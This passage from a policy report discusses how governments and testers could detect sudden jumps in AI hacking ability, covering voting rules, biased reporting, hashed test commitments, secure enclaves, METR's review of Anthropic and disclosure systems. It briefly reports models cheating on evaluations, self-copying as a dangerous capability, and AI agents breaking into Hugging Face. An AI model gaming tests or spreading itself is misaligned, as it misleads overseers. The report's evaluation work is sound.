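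A permanent index could save much of that time. If its operator keeps the tests' difficulties and slopes fixed and estimates only the new model's ability, the operator can publish a first estimate once about two usable scores arrive. However, nobody knows the difficulty of the newest and hardest tests well. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it, because few models have yet scored well on those tests. If the index rates a test three points too difficult, a model's score on that test will make the model look three points too capable. A quick estimate based mainly on new tests is therefore more likely to be a false alarm.

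### A voting rule

A government could avoid having to put firms' results on a common scale by asking each firm only whether a new model crossed the alarm threshold the firm had set beforehand. A yes-or-no answer would also reveal very little about the firm's secret test suite.

If 20 firms each have a false alarm rate of 5% and their errors are independent, the chance that an ordinary release sets off no alarms is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. A government that acted whenever any firm raised an alarm would therefore act wrongly on about 64% of ordinary releases.

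Waiting for three alarms greatly reduces false warnings. The chances of exactly zero, one and two false alarms are 35.8%, 37.7% and 18.9%, so the chance of three or more is about 7.5%, or one or two false warnings in 20 ordinary releases.

The three-alarm rule also misses more real jumps than a one-alarm rule would. If a jump has a 50% chance of setting off each firm's alarm, at least three of the 20 alarms will almost certainly go off. But if the chance is only 20%, the three-alarm rule catches 79% of jumps, while a one-alarm rule would catch 99%.

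A warning is most useful before a release, when perhaps five of the 20 firms have the model. Requiring alarms from three of these five firms would catch 6% of these harder-to-see jumps. Requiring two would catch 26%, with a false alarm rate of 2.3%. The number of alarms required should therefore depend on how many firms have tested the model.

Each firm also has to name the suite that decides its vote. Irregular ran three suites on GPT-6 Astra, and the gains over GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely between them. If every firm had three suites with independent errors and voted yes when any of them crossed a 5% threshold, each firm's false alarm rate would rise to 14%, and the three-alarm rule would go off on 56% of ordinary releases.

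### When firms make the same mistake

All these figures hold only if the firms' errors are independent. Suppose instead that the 20 firms form four groups of five, and firms in the same group always make the same mistakes because they use the same scaffold and tasks. One mistaken group then produces five alarms, and the three-alarm rule gives a false alarm on 18.5% of ordinary releases instead of 7.5%. If the government instead waits for alarms from two different groups, the rate falls to 1.4%.

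The overlap is usually only partial. Suppose some shared fault raises every firm's false alarm rate to 32% on one ordinary release in ten. The rate is 2% on the other releases, so each firm's average is still 5%. The fault might be a popular scaffold that suits the new model unusually well, or a leak of tasks that several firms use.

| Alarms required | Independent errors | Occasional shared fault |
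| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or more | 64% | 40% |
| 3 or more | 7.5% | 10% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 8% |

Requiring five alarms instead of three makes false warnings almost 30 times rarer if the firms' errors are independent, but hardly helps with the shared fault. When that fault occurs, it usually causes at least five firms to raise false alarms together. A government that looked only at each firm's average false-alarm rate couldn't tell the two situations apart.

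The four tests behind Mythos Preview's jump overlap. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both use flaws in V8. Anthropic ran its own models on those two and on SCONE-bench, so a mistake in how it set up the models could have affected three of the four tests, although ExploitBench's developers checked the results and transcripts for their test. AISI's ranges are the most independent confirmation because AISI wrote the tasks and ran them itself.

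Testers can also make the same error because they test the same model. If a developer gives every outside tester the same weak early version, they will all underestimate the final one, and their agreement will not be evidence that the released model is weak. Some tests of Mythos Preview used an early version like this. Firms with ordinary customer accounts can all underestimate a model in the same way if its safeguards make it refuse hacking tasks.

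*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found heavy overlap among eight safety benchmarks. Three underlying factors explained most of the differences between the 192 models it analysed. Hacking suites may overlap less, but 20 of them shouldn't be treated as 20 independent pieces of evidence without checking. One check is whether the firms' false alarms on past releases tended to coincide.

An index can also count the same evidence twice. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones roughly doubles its weight in their method. Epoch AI's cyber index included AISI's capture-the-flag collection as four separate tests, one for each difficulty level. That is reasonable if the levels measure different ranges of ability, but it gives one tester's set-up four entries.

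### Missing results and changed tests

The index formula can handle missing scores if the reason they are missing is unrelated to how well the model would have done. Kang warns that scores missing for other reasons can bias the estimates, and that enough models must have taken the same tests. When developers choose which scores to publish, whether a score is missing usually depends on how well the model did.

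Some results are missing for innocent reasons, but their absence still distorts the estimate. Epoch AI had to leave out Mythos Preview's three successes on AISI's Cooling Tower range because the Epoch index uses the average number of steps completed, which AISI hadn't published. Ziegler omitted Opus 4.7 from XBOW's chart for Mythos Preview because Opus 4.7 works with XBOW's system in an unusual way that made the chart's measure less relevant to it.

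Gaps can also appear when a model is too capable for the existing tests. According to Epoch AI, the general index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, and a domain index currently requires two between 5% and 95%. These rules keep out noisy estimates. But a model that jumped to above 95% on every test would get no domain estimate until someone released a harder test, so the operator should treat such a case as a warning.

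The safest way to handle a changed test is to treat it as a new one. OpenAI reworked its capture-the-flag set-up between o3 and GPT-5, and Epoch AI kept the two sets of results separate. Models that took only one version can still be compared through their other tests.

Published scores can change too. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview lists Opus 4.6 at 67% on CyberGym, but Epoch AI used an updated figure of 74%. With the 95% ceiling applied, the update cuts Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.6 by more than a third, from 1.06 to 0.67 in log odds. An operator should keep every version of the data so that it can tell whether an alarm came from a new model or a revised score.

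CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, avoided most of these problems by running the tests itself. To evaluate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it estimated the abilities of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, controlled the scaffolds and token budgets, and committed in advance to its tests, which included a secret programming suite named PortBench. The model matched American models that were about eight months old on CAISI's tests, compared with about two months old on the tests DeepSeek selected. CAISI's results were still incomplete, as it estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from part of the tasks, and its table of four models has only three scores for ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which its run of GPT-5.4 mini had technical problems.

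### What firms would have to report

Private companies won't usually let a government run their suites, so an operator depends on what they report. These fields would be enough to make a score usable without revealing any tasks:

| Field | What the operator needs it for |
| --- | --- |
| Exact model version, effort level and state of the safeguards | Keeping different configurations apart |
| Version of the suite, number of tasks and highest reachable score | Estimating the noise and correcting the ceiling |
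| Scaffold version and limits on tokens, time or steps | Separating a better model from a better set-up |
| Attempts per task and the rule for success | Converting best-of-eight scores and the like |
| Scores of at least two earlier models under the same conditions | Working out the suite's difficulty and slope |
| Refusals, excluded runs and suspected cheating | Telling a low score from a blocked one |
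| Origin of the tasks and scaffold, and who ran the test | Grouping firms whose errors may coincide |
| Dates of first access and of the result | Measuring lead time |

The scores of earlier models matter most. A suite has two unknowns, its difficulty and its slope, so the operator needs scores from at least two models of known ability, such as Ash and Birch in the example, to place it on the scale. Scores from more models would show whether the curve fits. If a firm reports only that a new model scored 60%, the operator cannot use the score.

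Rerunning old models needn't be very expensive. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that about ten tasks, each chosen based on the previous answers, were enough to estimate the full score on several safety benchmarks. This method hasn't been tested on hacking tasks that take hours.

Each effort level needs its own entry, as in the CursorBench results that Epoch AI republishes with the cost, tokens and steps per task. The general index instead uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings, as Gringras and Salahshoor explain. This favours models that testers have run more often. If five settings were equally good and each score had a standard error of four points, the highest score would on average be almost five points too high. A new model tested at five settings could then seem to beat an equally capable older one tested at a single setting.

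XBOW's report on Mythos Preview includes several of the fields, such as the action limit, the success rule and the kind of agent. But it doesn't give the number of tasks, so an outsider can't calculate how much of a difference might be due to chance.

Firms could go further and list the result for every task under an anonymous number. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for making such detailed results standard, so that researchers can find tasks that don't separate strong models from weak ones. An operator could then fit the curve task by task, so a suite would no longer gain weight when its owner split it in two.

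## Commercial bias and how a secret test can be checked

Detailed reporting helps only if the results are honest and complete, and most companies that run a secret test also have something to sell.

### Who gains from a dramatic result

XBOW's report that GPT-5 had nearly doubled its agent's performance was also good advertising for the agent. Booz Allen's customers are more likely to want its product for disrupting AI attackers if the Cyber Weapon Index alarms them. A testing firm benefits when a new model beats its old tests, because developers then need harder ones.

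Some firms rank their own models. Cursor puts its Composer models on the same leaderboard as their competitors. Cisco told Axios in summer 2026 that it had built an internal benchmark for its new security models because it had no better way to measure them. Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, said that if everyone scores 95% on the public benchmarks, companies may be training on them. That concern is reasonable, but a private benchmark is open to even more doubt when the company that wrote it also sells the model.

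Developers also use other companies' results to promote their models, as Anthropic did with Cursor's and Cognition's scores at the launch of Claude Fable 5. The developer gets praise from a company that looks independent, and the partner gets publicity and perhaps a better chance of early access to the next model. The scores may be accurate, but readers mostly hear from partners that saw large improvements, because a developer has no reason to quote the others.

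### How picking the best result inflates it

Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its predecessor. Several firms each test both models on 100 tasks of their own, which the models solve half the time. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is then 7.1 percentage points. Some firms will see a gain and others a loss, purely by luck. If only the firm with the largest gain publishes, readers will see an improvement that doesn't exist:

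| Firms that test | Average best result, in standard errors above the truth | Average false gain | Chance that some firm sees a gain of two standard errors or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 2% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 8 points | 11% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 13 points | 37% |
| 50 | 2.2 | 16 points | 68% |

Every firm in this example is honest and makes no mistakes. The error comes entirely from choosing which result to publish. A single firm can produce the same effect by running 20 tests and announcing the best one.

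Small test suites make this bias worse because their results vary much more, so the most impressive result at a launch is often the least reliable. For example, if five firms use 25 tasks each and five others use 400 each, the largest false gain will come from one of the small suites about nine times in ten.

A reader who knows how many firms tested the model can allow for the possibility that a reported gain came from the most impressed one. If XBOW's benchmark had 100 tasks, its gain with GPT-5 would be 3.7 standard errors. Even if XBOW had been the most impressed of 20 firms, luck would produce a gain that large only about 0.2% of the time. With 40 tasks, the gain would be 2.4 standard errors, and the chance would be 15%. XBOW hasn't said how many tasks there were, so readers can't tell which figure is closer.

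### Reasons to say less

Testers also have reasons to keep quiet. Developers give them access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. He thinks this is why testing windows are short and access is limited. Developers can refuse even a government institute. Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to AISI for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

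METR takes no payment for this kind of work. This removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers for access. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it wrote the first draft of the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access. It publishes these terms next to its findings, so readers can at least take them into account.

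A developer wants customers to think that its model is powerful, but it may not want regulators to think that the model has crossed a danger threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version of the report in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but a factor above two also seemed plausible to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

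Developers also withhold findings that could help their rivals. When Anthropic reported in April that its progress had sped up, it said that the gains it could identify came from human research and not from AI assistance. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public. Concern about helping rivals also affects how much access testers get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that evaluators who work for several developers could accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

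### Was Mythos hype?

The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview started an argument about whether Anthropic was warning the public or advertising. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Marcus guessed that the model was "probably not as bad as they say". He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model, and that nobody had explained the conditions under which it found vulnerabilities or how much people had helped. Another friend told him it was impossible to separate real concern from fear used as marketing. Marcus still praised Anthropic for holding the model back, and his main conclusion was that governments should oversee releases.

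James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, attributed some of the alarm to a public relations campaign, which he thought was meant to help the industry shape its own regulation. He argued that the leading cyber powers had probably had similar abilities for years, at greater cost. But he also wrote that Mythos makes vulnerabilities cheaper to find and exploit, and he expected a surge in cybercrime, mainly from groups that had lacked the resources. His view of Anthropic's motives is therefore compatible with the advance being real and important.

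The main evidence against the charge of hype comes from tests by organisations that weren't selling the model. AISI found that Mythos Preview could complete a network attack that no earlier model had finished, and Epoch AI later found a clear jump in the ability to write exploits. Anthropic also gave up sales, at least for a while, by restricting access, but this is weaker evidence because limiting a product to a few companies also attracts a lot of attention.

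The sceptics were wrong about exploit writing specifically, but Marcus's complaint was fair when he made it. AISI's results came out within eight days of the announcement, while results from sufficiently hard public benchmarks took 45 days. Until then, readers had to rely on Anthropic and its partners.

Other claims about Mythos are still hard to check. Anthropic apparently claimed that the model had made its staff four times as productive, which no hacking benchmark, public or private, can settle. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research complains that it isn't clear what Anthropic meant and that there is almost no public information about the survey behind the claim.

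OpenAI faced a similar suspicion when it disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises treating the disclosure as marketing until someone independently corroborates it, because it also advertises the models' abilities. Some corroboration already existed, since Hugging Face had described the intrusion five days before OpenAI did, without naming OpenAI, and had a log of more than 17,000 events. An outsider could therefore be confident that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but OpenAI's account of which models did it and what their instructions were needed separate checking. METR has since published a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour.

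### Fixing the test in advance with a digital fingerprint

The cheapest way to make a secret test more believable is to prove that it existed before the model did. A firm can do this without revealing any tasks:

1. It freezes everything that could affect the result: the tasks, the answer keys, the scoring program, the scaffold, the token limit and the rule for raising an alarm.
2. It puts all of this into one file and adds a long random number, called a salt.
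3. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. This string is the fingerprint. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one.
4. It publishes the fingerprint with a date, in a place where it can't change the entry later.
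5. When the model arrives, it runs the test and reports the score and whether the alarm went off.
6. It gives the file to a checker, who runs the same function. If the fingerprints match, the test and the alarm rule are the ones the firm fixed on that date.

The salt stops outsiders from uncovering the secret sentence by guessing. If a firm published the fingerprint of "We will raise an alarm if the score exceeds 60%" without a salt, an outsider who guessed the wording could try every percentage from 0 to 100 until the fingerprint matched.

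A firm can also fingerprint each task separately, with its own salt, and then publish a fingerprint of the whole list. A checker can then inspect ten tasks chosen at random while the rest stay secret. A sample of ten would include at least one broken task about 97% of the time if 30% of the tasks were broken, as OpenAI estimated for SWE-Bench Pro, but only about 40% of the time if 5% were broken. The firm would have to retire the ten tasks if the checker published them.

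Computing the fingerprint takes seconds and costs almost nothing. The main drawback is that the firm can't later repair a bad task or improve its scaffold without publishing a new fingerprint and explaining why.

A fingerprint proves that the firm didn't change its test or move its threshold after seeing the result, but not that the reported score is true, that the tasks are good, or that the firm tested the model it named. The firm must also publish the fingerprint before it first gets access to the model, not just before the public launch. Otherwise, a firm with two months of early access could try the model, write tasks that suit it, and publish the fingerprint a week before the launch.

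A dishonest firm could also publish fingerprints for five suites and later open only the one with the most impressive result. Its fingerprint would match, but the reported gain would be too high by an average of 1.2 standard errors. To prevent this, all of a firm's fingerprints should go into one numbered register that lets anyone reading a result see how many the firm never opened.

### Having an outsider rerun the test

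An outsider can check a firm's score by rerunning a random sample of the test's tasks. Suppose a firm claims that a model solved 80% of its 100 tasks, and an outsider reruns 25 of them chosen at random. If the true rate is 60%, the outsider has only a 3% chance of seeing 20 or more successes. A smaller exaggeration is harder to catch, because that chance rises to 19% if the true rate is 70%.

The outsider needs the same version of the model, which may no longer be available. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* recommends stable access to a model even after newer versions have replaced it. Such access lets others replicate the result and makes it harder for a developer to report only its best runs.

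A rerun with the same tasks and scaffold repeats any mistakes in them. A stronger check is for an outside evaluator to write its own hidden tasks. If the model also does much better than its predecessor on these, the gain probably isn't the result of one firm's choices. If it doesn't, the two test suites may just measure different skills, as Booz Allen's and BB Arena's do.

Running a test through the developer's interface also shows the developer the tasks. In an agent test, the developer receives every command the model types and everything the target computer sends back. The tester can keep the answer key secret, but this gives little protection when the model succeeds, because the record of a successful attempt is a worked solution. A developer that trained its next model on such records would be teaching it how to solve the test's tasks.

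A contract can forbid the developer from keeping or using the records, but the tester usually can't see whether the developer obeys. One defence is to use each task for only one release. A tester with 200 tasks could use 40 on each new model and then retire them, so the suite would last for five releases. But with only 40 tasks, a moderate jump is much harder to distinguish from luck, and the tester has to keep a few old models available to rerun on each new batch. The tester can still use retired tasks to detect leaks, by checking whether a later model knows details of them that it couldn't have worked out.

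The developer could instead give the tester a copy of the model, but that puts the developer's secrets at risk. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven kinds of security risk from outside testing, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the work ends. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. They describe developers restricting access because of such risks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need for effective tests.

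### Testing inside secure hardware

A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer chip that is meant to protect both the developer's model and the tester's tasks. Even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read its contents. The developer and the tester first agree on the program that will run the test. The chip loads this program, computes its fingerprint and signs a statement about it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Each side checks the statement before sending its encrypted secret. The program then runs the test and outputs only the score.

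If the program also fingerprints the model and the tasks, the signed statement links a particular model, test and score. The developer never sees the tasks, and the tester never sees the model's internals. This gives stronger evidence than a rerun through an ordinary interface, where the tester has to trust the developer about which model is answering.

Both sides still have to trust the chip. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware, and the risk is greatest when the attacker has physical access to the machine, as a developer normally would. Someone also has to check that the agreed program doesn't leak the tasks through its output. Even a perfect enclave only shows that the program ran as agreed, so a poor scaffold or a small token budget would still give a misleadingly low score.

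Cheating by the model is a bigger problem, and it made METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol hardly usable. Testers discover cheating by reading the record of what the model did, which they can't do if the enclave releases only the score. They could put an automatic cheating detector inside the enclave or have it release part of the record. But a detector can miss new ways of cheating, and the released text could reveal something the developer wants to protect.

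Enclaves are also hard to use in practice. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that all parties have to be online at the same time to use one, and that such tools probably need to become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone can rely on them at scale. For now, they seem best suited to short questions whose answers a program can score. A two-day hacking test that attacks a network of other computers is much harder to run inside an enclave.

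### Proving the result mathematically

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a working prototype for language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider first commits to a model and can then prove that this model produced a given response. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that a computation was done correctly. A verifier can check it without repeating the computation, and the proof can keep the model secret.

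Such a proof would prevent some of the mistakes described earlier. Anthropic gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money, which a user can't reliably detect from the answers. A tester using such a service could report a score for the wrong model. Proofs could also have shown which version of Mythos Preview each outside organisation had tested, if Anthropic had committed to each version separately.

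*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for proving inference on mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve of AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168. If the same overhead applied there, proving one such run would cost roughly $12,000 to $16,000, and proving all 12 would cost about $140,000 to $190,000. These costs are high for a routine test, but not for a result that might lead a government to restrict a model.

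A tester could avoid most of this cost by asking for proofs of a random sample. Suppose a test produces 1,000 responses of similar length. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of all of them, so that it can't change them later, and the tester then picks 50 for the developer to prove. The proofs add about 3.5 to 5 times the normal cost of the test, instead of 70 to 95 times. If another model had secretly written 10% of the responses, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. If it had written only 1%, the chance would be about 40%.

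To establish a score, a proof about a model's responses would also have to cover the scoring, or someone trustworthy would have to score the proved responses. Either is simple for a multiple-choice test, but success in a hacking test depends on what happened on the target computers, which a proof about the model's text doesn't cover. A proof also can't show that the tasks were sound, or that the firm didn't run the test 20 times and publish the best run. To address the repeated runs, the firm still needs to publish a fingerprint of its plan in advance.

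### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these methods can check a claim that rests on internal records and interviews. For that, the company has to give an outsider access. The best recent example is METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

METR's staff worked on its assessment of Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI usage. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Brinsa adds that METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. METR did not ask for or receive access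 to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's private capability index:

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
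| Alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed produced most of the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which may make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

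Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Only the first would be a reason to distrust the estimate of twice the pace.

The internal data did add information that public scores lacked. AISI had been unable to tell whether the strong models of spring 2026 were a one-off break or the start of faster progress. METR saw scores for newer, unreleased Anthropic models, which made a lasting change look more plausible. It also learned when each model had become available to most employees. Those dates track advances more accurately than launch dates do, and they exist even for models that never launch.

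METR was less sure of the cause. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but was only guessing that AI assistance now accounted for about 80% of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried many more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

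In informal emoji polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave these polls very little weight. The gap between twelvefold and twofold shows why Redwood Research wanted to know more about the survey behind the earlier claim of a fourfold gain. People can finish their own tasks much faster while the need for training runs and good ideas still limits the company's overall progress.

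Readers can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on redacted evidence. The redactions are more serious because, according to METR, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it. The estimate that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration is especially hard to assess, since METR used some of the redacted evidence to weigh the competing explanations.

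METR's record gives some reason to trust its judgement. In May, METR (2026) published a critical review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and crude to provide much evidence about the risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. It published its original review alongside a version updated after Anthropic planned changes, and told readers to rely on the original. An organisation that was mainly trying to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do this. Anthropic still gave METR extensive access three months later.

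Britain's House of Commons business committee has since tried to see the evidence, writing to Anthropic on November 27, but the company refused to hand over the unredacted assessment. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, said in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the hidden information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

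The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but not for withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and he asked for a copy on those terms by December 11. METR could publish a fingerprint of the unredacted text now, so that if the MPs ever receive a copy, they can confirm that nobody has changed it.

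## Passing warnings to governments

If XBOW's tests show a jump in a new model's capability and an outside checker confirms it, XBOW still has to find an official who will take the report and can act on it. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a system for passing on such reports after interviewing 66 experts from governments, AI companies, think tanks, testing organisations and universities.

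They borrowed the idea from software security, where people who find a flaw usually tell the maker privately so that it can be fixed before attackers learn of it. They use "dual-use capability" to mean a skill that poses a serious risk to security or public health, such as automated hacking or help with building biological weapons. Many such skills are also useful to defenders.

### The path of one report

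In the proposal's own example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The report then goes through these steps:

1. The developer files it with a coordinator, a small government office that takes in reports on every kind of dangerous capability.
2. The coordinator's staff work out which risk the report concerns and send it to the agency that leads on that risk. For hacking, this is CISA, the US cyber defence agency.
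3. CISA checks the finding with the government's own testers. It finds the result alarming and takes it to the National Security Council, which coordinates the president's response to emergencies. The developer meanwhile tightens security around the model.
4. Agencies responsible for particular sectors, such as energy, work with the developer and use the model to find and repair flaws.
5. A year later, a hostile state builds an equally capable model, and its attacks achieve very little.

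The good outcome depends on a full year's head start, but in 2026 OpenAI released a model whose hacking ability was far above the old trend only about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Besides developers, O'Brien and colleagues list contracted testers, government evaluators and independent security researchers among those who could file reports. They don't mention companies that build products on other firms' models, but XBOW or Cursor could presumably file as independent researchers. O'Brien and colleagues treat independent researchers with some caution because their reports may be numerous and often wrong. Reporters with a good record would get an electronic signature that moves their reports to the front of the queue.

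Each risk would have a standing working group of agencies, companies and other organisations, and the coordinator could send a report to the whole group at once. A report on biological weapons might go to companies that make DNA to order, so that they can screen orders better. No existing agency is responsible for some capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, so the coordinator would handle those until it found a more suitable organisation.

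Officials would decide how urgently to act using a scale like the one CISA applies to software flaws, which runs from "Track" to "Act". Everyone would have to agree on roughly what the categories mean. Otherwise, one person might use "high" for a capability expected to cause ten deaths and another might use it for one expected to cause a thousand.

The proposal does not set a filing deadline but cites two precedents. A 2022 law gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident to CISA, and federal agencies have one hour.

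### Secrecy and legal protection

An early report helps defenders only while attackers either don't know the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want the report to reach defenders before the public, and they want the coordinator to collect no more than it needs to sort reports. They admit that these limits conflict with wider outside testing, because each additional tester might notice a danger but might also reveal it.

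Reporting can carry legal risks. A tester who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets may break the law by possessing the answer. Checking whether a model can design an illegal drug might require making the drug. Companies also worry that officials will leak their trade secrets, and many employees and contractors have signed non-disclosure agreements.

The proposed remedy is a law modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from liability when they share signs of a cyberattack. Companies could then report a capability without risking regulatory penalties or the loss of trade secrets. The law would also protect employees and contractors from retaliation for reporting, and their reports would go to officials who understand AI. A hired tester like Irregular would probably benefit most from a protection that overrides non-disclosure agreements.

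### What the proposal asks of Congress

O'Brien and colleagues ask Congress to make reporting mandatory for developers of the most advanced models and to choose an office to receive the reports. The candidates are CISA, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the same department's AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), and an office of the Department of Energy. The law would also set up standard forms, legal protection and the working groups.

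The office would need an estimated 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, which is cheap compared with building a good private test suite.

An order from President Biden already required developers to report some test results to the export-control bureau when O'Brien and colleagues were writing. They doubted that this requirement would last, because the order relied on a power that governments had mostly used for limited surveys of the defence industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

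Several of the experts interviewed raised an objection that applies to any warning system built around jumps. If officials react only to sudden gains, a long series of small ones can add up to the same danger without triggering a warning. A coordinator would therefore need a second trigger, set at a fixed level of ability, to catch models that stay on trend.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an order on frontier models on June 2, 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, as the order is titled, sets up four arrangements that could carry information about AI capabilities:

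| Arrangement | Who takes part | What passes through it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classified benchmarking | National security and cyber agencies | The government's own measurements of hacking skill |
| Voluntary framework | Developers | Models, for the government to examine |
| Trusted partners | Companies that developers and the government select together | Early access to models |
| Clearinghouse | The AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure | Software vulnerabilities and patches |

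The benchmarking process sets the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spy agency, makes that decision after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether an unfinished model will qualify. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.

The 30-day period in the order comes before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, who get it before the public, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before release. The government could therefore have a model well over 30 days before people without early access. But this section of the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval of new models, so a developer can decline.

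None of the four arrangements collects capability findings from firms that only use models. If XBOW found that a new model broke into twice as many websites as the last one, it could send the clearinghouse each flaw the model discovered, but the order creates no place to send the comparison. Cursor, whose tests measure programming, would have even less to submit. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but that sends information out of government. The order doesn't forbid a trusted partner from telling an official what it saw, but it includes no request for such reports and no protection for companies that make them.

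The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, which the government launched on July 14 as Gold Eagle. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026), the clearinghouse had already begun taking in and prioritizing vulnerabilities. A sudden rise in submissions might hint at a better model, but Glasswing showed how hard it is to separate the effect of a new model from that of a bigger search budget. If Gold Eagle asked submitters which model found each flaw and how much the search cost, it could separate these effects much better.

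### The framework that nobody published

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On August 3, an official said they had finished on time but would not publish it. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast ..." the official said. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) adds that the order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold, but not the framework. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry still didn't know which models the framework covered.

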